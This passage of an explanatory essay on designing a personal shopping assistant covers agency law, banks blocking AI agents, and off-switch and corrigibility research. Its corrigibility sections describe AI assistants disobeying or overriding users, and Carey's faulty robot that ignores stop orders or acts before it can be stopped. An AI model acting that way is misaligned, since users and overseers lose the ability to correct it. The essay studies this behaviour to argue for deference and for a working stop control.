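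An assistant that serves only its user rarely has such a reason. The shopper might tell hers to refuse any order for ready meals until spring, because she expects to be tempted. If she later changes her mind, nobody else is worse off. Delaying the change by a day would protect her from a passing temptation. A permission she could not withdraw would restrict her much more than that purpose requires.

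### What US law counts as authority

Agency law covers acts that one person performs on behalf of another, called the principal. In the United States it is mainly state law developed by courts, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out its rules. An agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to act. A good guess about the principal's wishes is not enough by itself, but the principal can communicate them through conduct as well as words. If a human assistant places orders without being asked and her employer accepts them for months, she may gain authority to place them. The sample permission rules this out by stating that the user's silence never expands the permission.

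A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then counts as if she had authorised it from the start. Keeping the groceries can be enough to ratify an order, but generally only if she knows the material facts, such as that the order went beyond what she had allowed. She must accept or reject the transaction as a whole, so she cannot keep the coffee and disown the rest.

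The principal can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even if she promised not to, except in special cases such as authority that secures a debt. The withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it. She may still be bound by what the agent buys from a shop that reasonably believes, from her earlier conduct, that the agent acts for her. A shopper who withdraws her assistant's permission to buy should therefore also remove its access to her supermarket account.

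These rules apply to software only by analogy. The *Restatement* comments that a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and can be neither a principal nor an agent. This may leave the user in a weaker position than if she had hired someone, because a principal can often refuse to be bound when a human agent exceeds her authority, while a court may treat a tool's unintended result as the user's own act.

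The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, calls such a program an "electronic agent", though it does not make the program a legal agent. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The shopper therefore cannot escape a contract her assistant made with the supermarket's automated checkout merely because no person looked at the order.

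Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes. Suppose she types 20 instead of 2 on a shopping site that gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can avoid the order if she promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and has not benefited from them. But the section covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If her assistant enters the 20, she arguably did not make the error. A confirmation page may also count as a chance to correct it, even if only the assistant saw the page.

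She would then depend on the ordinary law of mistake and the shop's refund policy. A written permission could help her show the assistant's maker that the order exceeded her instructions, but the maker's terms of service may limit what she can recover. The designer can protect her better by choosing shops that accept returns.

### When a bank or shop refuses the assistant

Even a clear permission binds only the people who agreed to it. Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, reported on 22 October that large American banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, but most banks require customers to log in themselves, so the access broke the banks' rules.

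Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. Citi still lets customers give some approved services limited, read-only access to their accounts, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents including Meta's Muse. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab is developing a connection that would let assistants look up balances but not move money.

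A password is a poor way to limit what an assistant may do. Whoever holds it can usually do most of what the customer can, so a customer who shares hers to get help with a budget also lets the assistant transfer her savings. The bank cannot see what she told the assistant to do. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent at all. With a read-only connection, the bank enforces the limit itself, so the customer does not have to rely on the assistant to stay within it.

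There is less evidence that agents went beyond their instructions. Mills's unnamed sources said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users. But she also reports that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's actions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money because of the activity.

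Banks also have a commercial reason to keep assistants out. In a report cited by The Paypers, the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could move idle cash into accounts that pay more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The security risk is real, but a bank that profits when its customers leave cash idle should not be the only one to decide which assistants those customers may use.

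Liability is a further obstacle. Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it would limit agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic transfers, protects a customer against unauthorised transfers, but generally not against those made by someone she gave her login details to, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. How the rule applies to an AI agent is unsettled. A customer who has shared her password should therefore tell both the bank and the assistant when she withdraws permission, and change the password.

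Shops can refuse too. Engadget reports that Delta, United Airlines and Amazon do not allow agents to make purchases. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's warning that some websites may block agents unintentionally and that fraud checks may stop legitimate purchases. This can happen even after the user has approved a payment with her fingerprint.

For the Thursday order, the assistant should first confirm that the supermarket accepts orders from software. It should also place the order early enough to learn before the six o'clock deadline whether the shop has accepted it, which may mean moving the shopper's own cut-off to half past five. If the shop declines the order, the assistant should tell her while she can still place it herself. It should not pose as her on the shop's phone line to get round the refusal.

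## Deciding whether to follow an order that contradicts the prediction

On an ordinary Thursday, the model gives a 98% chance that the shopper wants her usual basket, and she has given the assistant standing permission to order it. At noon the assistant tells her it will order at six. She replies, "Not this week." The assistant should order anyway if it goes by the prediction alone.

An assistant that cancels shows *deference*: it follows the user's decision even when its own estimate favours a different one. Under the sample permission, the assistant must already do this when she says "stop". The designer must still decide whether such a rule should have exceptions, and how the assistant should handle orders that no permission mentions. The case for deference begins with the same kind of calculation that lets the assistant act unasked.

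### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot can act without consulting her, tell her what it intends to do and wait for her to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do what is best for her. She knows how much she would value the action, but the robot is uncertain.

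Suppose a shop gives no refunds, and a wanted order is worth +10 to the shopper and an unwanted one −40, on a scale where not ordering is zero. Over the whole year, she wants the order with a probability of 0.92, so ordering without consulting her is worth 9.2 − 3.2 = 6.0 on average. If she decides and always judges correctly, only wanted orders go through, and the average is 9.2. Deferring to her therefore gains 3.2 by preventing the expected loss from unwanted orders.

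Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both a good and a bad result are possible. The proof depends on treating her decision as information about what she wants. A robot that modelled the off switch as a random event would gain nothing by waiting.

People do make mistakes, of course. If the shopper errs at a rate *e*, whether she wants the order or not, deferring is worth

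$$9.2(1-e) - 3.2e = 9.2 - 12.4e$$

This stays above 6.0 until she is wrong about 26% of the time. That limit is lower if she loses any points by being asked, and a loss of 1.5 points per question lowers it to about 14%.

The limit also depends on the prediction, as the next table shows for the rates in the shopper's record.

| Chance that she wants the order | Best the assistant can do alone | Value if she decides without error | Her decision is better if she errs less than |
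|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (holiday weeks) | 0, by not ordering | 4.0 | 14% |
| 88% (low estimate, ordinary weeks) | 4.0 | 8.8 | 35% |
| 92% (all weeks) | 6.0 | 9.2 | 26% |
| 98% (ordinary weeks) | 9.0 | 9.8 | 8% |
| 99.9% (high estimate, ordinary weeks) | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |

Overconfidence is dangerous here because the assistant has less reason to follow her orders when the model is more confident. Suppose she errs 15% of the time. An assistant that treats the 98% as accurate will ignore her. But the true rate could be 88% given her record, and in that case ignoring her loses about 2.8 points a week.

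The 26% limit still applies after she has said no, because acting and deferring differ only in the weeks when she refuses. At an error rate of 5%, she would refuse about 12 orders in 100, and she would have wanted the groceries in nearly five of those weeks, so about 38% of her refusals would be mistakes. The assistant should still obey, because ordering against a refusal would on average do her 3.8 points of good and 24.9 points of harm.

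Apart from the interruption, deferring to her is worse than acting without asking only when she refuses by mistake. If she carelessly says "yes", the assistant places the order it would have placed anyway.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat a human who errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

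$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

π(U) is the probability that the user allows an act of value U, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as U increases. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is uncertain enough and her decisions follow the value of the act closely enough.

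Their example of a case that fails this test is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the child cannot judge its driving, so it should not offer her an off switch. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the child's limited reasoning.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when users reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. If a routine model reports its best guess without a probability, the assistant therefore has no basis for deferring to an order that contradicts that guess. But designers cannot simply add uncertainty, because in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted was easier to correct but produced less value.

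The argument assumes that the robot already aims at the user's good. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this objection and calls that aim "a difficult open problem". A shopping assistant may fall short of it because it also values commissions. If the shopper errs 20% of the time, deferring scores only 0.7 points higher than acting. An assistant that counts a commission as three extra points per order would prefer acting, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that it defers to her.

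### Why plain obedience can serve the user worse

If the shopper sometimes gives an order that doesn't match what she wants, an assistant that always obeys will repeat her mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how much she could gain from one that sometimes disobeys.

In their model, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot chooses whether to follow it. Both want the same result. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, as in the routine models described earlier. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She is *noisily rational*, meaning that she is more likely to order a more valuable action but doesn't always order the best one. To keep the analysis simple, each step is independent of the last.

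They measure obedience, the probability that the robot does what its user ordered, and the autonomy advantage, the average extra value the robot produces compared with obeying every time. A robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying, since otherwise it does exactly what a blindly obedient robot would do.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot picks the action with the highest expected value, averaged over the human's possible preference weights given all her orders so far. On average, this robot does at least as well as one that blindly obeys. It does better unless the human is perfectly rational, in which case it also always obeys.

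In a simplified example, the shopper orders one of two coffees each week and picks the wrong one 20% of the time. If she has ordered the first coffee nine times and the second once, the odds are about 65,000 to 1 that she prefers the first. An assistant that delivers the first coffee every week has the advantage of correcting her mistake, while an obedient one brings her the wrong coffee that week.

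The example also shows the danger of a calculation that assumes her preference never changes. If she ordered the second coffee because a guest drinks it, the assistant has overruled a deliberate choice. She would have to order the second coffee eight more times to bring the odds back to even.

Milli and colleagues then simulated the trade-off with ten possible actions and ten features. As the robot learned the weights, its advantage rose towards the maximum and its obedience fell, until it followed only optimal orders. More erratic humans eventually gained more from a disobedient robot, but the robot took longer to learn from them because their orders were poorer evidence. The simulated people had preferences that fit the model's form, so the results show what is possible and do not predict how a real assistant would perform.

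### What happens when the model is wrong

The same study tested robots with incorrect models of the human. When the model left out features that mattered to her, the robot obeyed too little and could leave her worse off than blind obedience would have. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed too much but still served her better than blind obedience. A designer who is unsure whether holidays or guests affect the groceries should therefore include them in the model.

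The robot may also misjudge how often she makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues found that this did not affect a robot that chose the weights that made her orders most probable. The error multiplies all those weights by the same number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers is a special case of this approach. The theoretically best robot is more vulnerable to this error because it weighs her orders against its prior expectations. If it wrongly assumes that she is careless, it will discount what she tells it.

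The simpler robot is also more obedient at first. It will follow her first order if any robot that infers her preferences would, and it refuses only an order that no set of weights could make the best choice. Suppose the shop offers a small, a medium and a large basket, and the model represents them by size alone. The large basket is best if more is better, and the small one if less is better, so no weight on size can explain why she chose the medium basket, which fits her fridge.

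Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether a model fitted to each order alone would have chosen the same action. If the model would often have chosen a different action, the robot keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were missing.

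The test would have missed the shopper's holiday pattern. With only two options, ordering the usual basket or not, some weight can explain each choice taken alone, so the model always passes. The check by context described earlier would find the pattern. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

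Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, doubts that any such scheme can replace a working stop button. In one of his games, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky act whatever she tells it. This loses her an average of 2.5 points per game, more than she can win in all the other cases together.

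Letting her order a shutdown does not help if the robot decides whether to comply, because it wrongly calculates a large gain from continuing. If the programmers make it obey a shutdown order automatically, she can ask for the safe act, stop the robot when it does anything else, and earn 0.9 on average. A faulty robot may still avoid reaching the point where she can stop it. Similarly, a grocery assistant trained to maximise completed orders might order at 11:55, before the noon message gives her a chance to refuse.

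Carey also shows how the ten-order test can miss an error. Suppose the assistant's records give two soups the same product code, and the shopper always chooses the one without cream. The model predicts "soup" correctly every time and passes, but once it takes over, it may buy the creamy one every week. If the records confused "stop" with another command, the model could pass the test and then ignore the shopper whenever she tried to stop it.

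He therefore wants a small, separate stop module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the software is wrong. The code that handles "stop" should cancel the Thursday order without using the routine model, just as the code for the £50 limit checks the total without it.

### Reading an order as a message

A correctly programmed model can still misread the user if it treats her current action as one more sample of her habits. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this can happen in a toy building task. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

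The person wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. A robot that interprets her move as if she were working alone assumes that someone building the first shape would always make this move, and someone building the second would make it half the time. Her move therefore only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot began with more than a two-thirds probability on the second shape, it still considers the second more likely and puts its block on top. If she put her block on top instead, the robot would complete the wrong shape with a block at the side, so she cannot get the shape she wants either way.

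The routine model's 92% is well above two-thirds. Suppose that on Thursday afternoon the shopper puts flour in her online basket because she plans to bake this week and doesn't want the usual order. If the assistant assumes that someone who wanted the usual order would add flour half the time, its estimate of the chance that she wants something different rises only from 8% to 15%, and it adds all her usual groceries to the flour.

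Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person knows it is watching and chooses her move partly to inform it. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the second shape would put her block on top, so a block at the side means she wants the first, whatever the robot expected beforehand. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where the person loses nothing by signalling. They tested the method by computation on the block task, not with people, and a shopper who adds flour may not be thinking of the assistant.

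A plain command avoids the difficulty, since nobody who wants the usual order has a reason to type "not this week". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of proactive assistants, similarly treats a correction as evidence rather than a failure. The designer should keep direct instructions separate from the behavioural data used to train the model, so that 46 earlier orders cannot override one clear refusal.

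### When the assistant knows something she does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. In practice, the assistant may know that the shop will close next week, while the shopper knows that she will be away. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each side has only part of the information.

In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

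| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks without saying what kind of code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of +1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to +1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

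If the assistant can also tell her which code it has, she runs the code only when it matches her system, and the average rises to +2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the user without losing value.

Partial explanations are less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. The extra message makes the best result reachable, but only if the assistant sometimes acts without deferring. They do not know how often such games arise in real life. They also assume that asking has no drawback, although they cite earlier work showing that the original result depends on this assumption. A phone notification has room for only a few words and takes some of the shopper's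 attention, so the assistant can't explain everything, and asking does have a drawback.

For the Thursday order, warning her is nearly always better than disobeying her. The assistant can cancel at once and reply, "Cancelled. The shop is closed next Thursday. You can restore this order until six." If she had forgotten the closure, she can change her mind in a few seconds. If she had a reason the assistant didn't know about, it has done no harm. The same message lets her undo a mistaken tap, which matters if more than a third of her refusals are slips.

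Telling the user what the assistant knows works less well when there is no time, when she cannot understand the information, or when revealing it would expose someone else's secret. Even then, the assistant needs good evidence that the information would change her decision before it goes against her order.

### Why accuracy may not be the point

The arguments so far value the user's decision for its results. But people may be entitled to decide about their own affairs even when someone else would decide better. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." He thought others could still advise the person, argue with him or plead with him.

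One of Mill's reasons is that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings better than outsiders do. An accurate routine model weakens this reason more than his others. He also thought that people develop judgement by using it, and that a person's own way of arranging his life is best partly because it is his own. An assistant that corrected all the shopper's choices might improve her dinners but leave her with less practice at choosing them.

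Mill was mostly writing about the law and public opinion, which can punish people. An assistant has some of the power he worried about because it can spend the shopper's money against her instructions, even though it cannot punish her.

Later philosophers separated the right to decide from the quality of the decision. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg compared a competent adult's authority over her own life to a country's sovereignty over its territory, which the country keeps even if it governs itself badly. Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) argues that the wrong of paternalism is replacing someone's judgement, on a matter within her control, in the belief that one's own is better. An assistant that relies on its 98% prediction to order after the shopper has refused does this, even if she is later glad to have the groceries.

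Sarah Conly replies in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people make predictable mistakes that defeat their own goals, and that stopping them can serve those goals better than leaving them alone. She would support a ban on cigarettes, for example. Her argument applies to some of the shopper's refusals, since a mistaken tap that leaves the shopper without food does nothing for her freedom. But Conly defends public rules that rest on strong evidence of serious harm and whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. A purchase record is much weaker evidence, and the company that interprets it may profit from the conclusion.

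*Nudge* (2008), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, popularised the milder view that every design influences people, so designers should choose defaults that leave people better off by their own standards and make it easy to choose otherwise. This supports having the assistant propose the usual basket, but not having it ignore "not this week", because that reply is the easy way to opt out that Thaler and Sunstein want people to have.

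Feinberg accepts one kind of interference, often called soft paternalism. Others may step in when a choice is not really voluntary, perhaps because the person is confused or misinformed. They may also step in for long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. A bystander may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk of falling, and he understands it, he may cross.

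An assistant can question an order that is both out of character and hard to undo. If the shopper asks for twenty bottles of milk, it can ask once whether she meant two. The routine model can show that the order is unusual, but once she confirms it, the model gives no further reason to doubt it. Buying the milk may still require her to raise the £50 limit, but she set that limit herself.

### Preventing immediate harm

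Guide dogs learn to refuse certain commands. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward and a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that artificial assistants need a similar ability and describes what it might look like at six levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent can do by itself | Mirsky's example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
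| 0 | Follow a fixed program | None, though a robot arm with a faulty motor may seem to refuse |
| 1 | Support what the user does | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
| 2 | Carry out well-defined sub-tasks | A robot vacuum refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path |
| 3 | Act alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a person's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
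| 4 | Act alone within constraints that people set | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Act alone in all conditions | A farming system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

Mirsky recommends a five-step process that she developed with Peter Stone. The agent starts from a standing objective, such as keeping the handler safe. It works out the handler's current objective and how she plans to achieve it, then checks whether the plan conflicts with either objective. If it does, the agent looks for a response, such as asking a question, suggesting a different plan or refusing. A guide robot might notice that a turn is safe but leads to a dangerous crossing, and suggest another route to the same place.

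The examples differ in how much control they take from the user. When the vacuum does not carry out an order, its owner can still sweep the floor. The grammar checker changes a document after its user has rejected the change, although Mirsky says elsewhere that at this level the user decides whether to accept a correction. A lawyer might have kept the error because she was quoting someone. Overriding her is hard to defend when the software could flag the error again before she files the document.

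Mirsky also lists Electric Elves as an early case of disobedience at the first level. But Friday volunteered its user for a talk when he had not responded, which is different from acting against his order.

A guide dog that refuses a command to step in front of a car has unusually good grounds for doing so. It can see the car and the handler can't, there is no time to explain, and the handler almost certainly doesn't want to be hit. She has also chosen to work with a dog trained to refuse. None of these grounds comes from a model of her routine. Even if she had crossed that road at eight every morning for a year, the dog could not work out from that record whether a car was coming today.

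Groceries rarely create such emergencies. Suppose the shopper orders peanut sauce, which she has never bought before. Fifty weeks without peanuts could mean she is allergic to them, dislikes them or never thought of buying them. The routine model can flag the sauce as unusual, but the assistant needs her allergy record and the product label to identify a danger. The assistant also has hours to warn her. If she replies that the sauce is for a colleague, the assistant should order it.

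Mirsky observes that the more advanced kinds of disobedience appear mainly in navigation, where goals are clear and sensors give fast feedback. She expects more difficulty in fields such as education and mental health, where goals are complex and feedback is slow. She recommends starting with fully cooperative settings and clearly defined boundaries, with human designers keeping ultimate control. The user of a personal assistant also needs to know which orders it may refuse, so control by the designer is not enough. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a capacity to disobey. A scammer might use an email to persuade the assistant that ignoring its user would protect her.

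### Protecting other people

Mill's principle permits interference to prevent harm to others, and a user's claim to decide is weaker when someone else bears the consequences. The Colorado thermostat lockout was justified on similar grounds. An ordinary order can raise the same problem. Suppose a user leaves for a week in January and tells her assistant to turn the heating off completely. If a pipe freezes and bursts, the water may ruin the flat below.

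If a user orders the heating off before a trip, her routine may show that she normally leaves it at 12°C, which is a reason to ask whether she meant to turn it off. To judge the danger of frozen pipes, the assistant needs the weather forecast and some knowledge of the plumbing, neither of which is in her routine. She may have drained the pipes that morning, for example. If the assistant warns her and she insists, it should follow the order unless she or her building has already agreed to a minimum temperature. A fixed minimum is easier to defend than a prediction because she can know about it before she leaves.

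Sometimes a routine does show that another person depends on the user. A parent who collects a child at five every weekday might tell the assistant to cancel today's taxi to the school. The assistant can infer from the routine that the order is unusual and that a child may be waiting, but not whether the other parent has agreed to go. This justifies asking her immediately, but not keeping the taxi against her instructions.

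Declining to take part is different from overriding the user. If she tells the assistant to invoice a client for work she never did, it can refuse to send the invoice, and she can still send it herself. An assistant that warned the client would be using its access to her affairs against her, and would need much stronger grounds. In either case, the assistant needs evidence about the work and the client, because years of identical monthly invoices show only that the new one looks normal.

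### Holding the user to an earlier instruction

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore his later pleas. Psychiatrists and philosophers use the term "Ulysses contract" for an agreement in which someone with a recurring mental illness consents, while well, to treatment she may refuse during an episode.

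Such an instruction changes the argument about paternalism because both orders come from the user. Gerald Dworkin argued in *Paternalism* (1972) that reasonable people might agree in advance to limited interference as insurance against their own lapses. Mill set an outer limit. He held that a person cannot validly sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up permanently.

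The shopper who asked her assistant to refuse ready meals until spring has made a small agreement of this kind. One Thursday in February she orders three lasagnes. She may be giving in to the temptation she foresaw, or she may have broken her wrist and be unable to cook. The assistant should follow her earlier instruction in the first case and her new order in the second.

The routine model cannot tell these cases apart because it learned from months of ready meals and predicts the lasagnes whatever the reason. It might show that she tends to give in on days when she works late, which would help to time a reminder. But past lapses do not prove that today's order is another one. The model also could not have created the restriction, because her habits alone do not show what she wants to give up.

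The assistant should therefore restrict her orders only if she has explicitly told it what to refuse, until when, and how she can end the restriction. A one-day delay suits many temptations, but the supermarket stops taking orders at six, so a delay that begins at five on Thursday postpones the lasagnes by a week. She can choose a shorter delay or list exceptions such as illness when she sets the rule. During the delay, she can still walk to the shop and buy a lasagne, and the assistant should order the rest of her basket and remind her that she set the restriction herself.

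## Letting the user override the assistant, and learning from it

An assistant that obeys "not this week" helps the shopper only if she can say it in time. Zhao and Xu (2025) conclude in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* that users need ways to correct or override an AI system's decisions, because its errors are less predictable than those of conventional software. For an override to work, the user has to notice the act, know what the assistant did and have time to respond, and she must still be able to change it.

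### What each form of override needs

| Override | What happens on Thursday | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The shopper sees the basket and the total before the assistant buys anything | She has to read the preview, and it has to match what the assistant will buy |
| Delay | The assistant announces the order at noon and places it at six | She has to see the message before six |
| Stop | She halts the assistant while it is checking out | The control has to work at once and show her which steps the assistant has already completed |
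| Undo | She cancels the order or returns the goods | She has to know what the assistant bought, and the shop has to take it back |
| Edit | She removes the soup and keeps the rest | She needs an itemised list, and the shop has to accept changes |
| Switch off | She ends all ordering by the assistant | She has to find the switch, cancel any order already placed and have another way to shop |

Stopping an act halfway is the hardest kind of override to design. If the assistant has paid £2 to hold a delivery slot but has not yet bought the groceries, the message "stopped" leaves the user unsure whether food is coming. The assistant should tell the user that the slot is still held and the order is empty.

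People who use agents that operate a web browser often have to supervise them in this way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts about such agents going wrong and interviewed 14 users. The failures included buying the wrong item or quantity and sending messages to the wrong person. Users coped partly by watching the agent work and stepping in, which took considerable effort. A shopper who has to watch the checkout every Thursday may save little effort by delegating the grocery order. Users also complained about excessive requests for confirmation. The researchers selected posts about problems, so the study does not show how common the problems are.

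### What a two-hour cancellation window changes

Suppose the supermarket lets customers cancel for free within two hours of ordering and gives no refunds after that. The assistant places the £42 order at six. If the shopper does not want it and cancels by eight, she loses only the moment it takes to tap a button, and the outcome is worth 0.6 to her on the scale used earlier. If she misses the deadline, she has paid £42 for food she does not want, and the outcome is worth −2. The value of an unwanted order therefore depends on how often she cancels in time.

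| Share of unwanted orders she cancels in time | Average value of an unwanted order | Order without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.00 | 0.95 |
| 50% | −0.70 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.50 |

When the prediction is 92%, the assistant should order without asking if she would catch at least about 40% of the unwanted orders. At 88%, the low estimate for ordinary weeks, she would have to catch about 64%. In a holiday week, the assistant should ask even if she would catch every unwanted order, because the prediction of 40% is below the lowest threshold in the table.

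The designer has to measure how often the user notices the orders she doesn't want. She may open nine receipts out of ten within two hours and still miss most of the unwanted orders, because she is usually travelling in the weeks when she doesn't need groceries.

The shop stops taking orders at six, so if she cancels at seven she cannot order anything else. If the assistant placed the order at four instead, the cancellation window would close at six, and she could replace the basket as well as cancel it. But she would lose the two hours she has in the evening to cancel. The earlier time suits someone who often changes her basket, and the later one suits someone who usually keeps it but reads her messages after work.

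### A house that put a price on discomfort

Software can learn from overrides so that the user needs fewer of them. *The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes an early attempt in a former schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado. A system called ACHE could control 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, the water heater and the heating. Sensors in each room recorded light, sound, temperature, movement and the state of the doors and windows. ACHE treated each manual adjustment as a sign that it had failed to meet the resident's needs.

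Its other aim was to save energy. Either aim would be easy alone, since the heating could stay at 70°F (21°C) all day or everything could stay off. Mozer combined the two by expressing both in dollars. ACHE looked for the policy with the lowest expected average cost,

$$J(t_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lim_{K\to\infty}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+K}\big(d(x_t)+e(u_t)\big)\right]$$

Here *d(x<sub>t</sub>)* is the discomfort in the state of the house at time *t*, and *e(u<sub>t</sub>)* is the price of the energy that ACHE's decision uses. The sum runs over *K* time steps, and dividing by *K* gives the average per step.

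An override has no natural dollar value, so Mozer needed what he calls a "misery-to-dollars conversion factor". He explored two ways to set it. One estimated the productivity residents lost when ACHE ignored their wishes. The other adjusted the factor over several months according to how much residents were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

Suppose that each override counts as 50 cents and that warming the living room before a resident gets home costs 30 cents. ACHE should heat the room if there is more than a 60% chance that she would otherwise turn up the thermostat. If fuel prices double, heating costs 60 cents, and ACHE should leave the room cold even when it is certain that she will object. She can still turn up the heat each evening, but ACHE counts this only as a 50-cent cost of leaving the room cold, not as an instruction to warm it the next day. This can be reasonable for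 heating, where residents must trade comfort against bills, provided that they agree with the price. An assistant that treated "never buy from this shop" in the same way would break the instruction whenever the discount was large enough.

ACHE learned how much light a resident wanted in three or four visits to a room. The first time she entered, it left the light off. If she switched the light on, ACHE chose the lowest brightness on her next visit, and it chose a higher setting each time she turned the light up. To save more energy, it also occasionally tried a dimmer setting than the one it believed best. If she did not complain, ACHE revised its estimate, and it would eventually treat the dimmer setting as the best one.

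That last step treats the lack of an override as consent. But a resident may leave a light dim because her hands are full or because she is tired of correcting the house. Mozer's evidence doesn't establish how often this happened. In simulations based on real occupancy data, ACHE's heating control had a lower total cost than three alternatives, but that total depends on the assumption that overrides measure discomfort properly.

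Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a commercial feature with the same weakness. The feature gradually changed a thermostat's schedule over several weeks, and the company reported that the final schedule used 5–10% less heating and cooling on average. Users could change the temperature or the schedule at any time. If a user did nothing, the new schedule stayed, whether she approved of it or had not noticed it.

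### What Nest owners could not understand or correct

The Nest thermostat went on sale in October 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a weekly schedule from the temperatures people set and switched to an energy-saving setting after its motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed one. In ten of the households, the main user also kept a diary for three weeks.

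Most participants liked the thermostat, largely because it was easy to control by phone, but they disagreed about how well it learned. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said the learning did not work well.

One man lowered the temperature while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and his Nest thermostat treated the change as a new daily habit. He told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it." He could change the temperature whenever he liked, but he had no way to mark a change as temporary.

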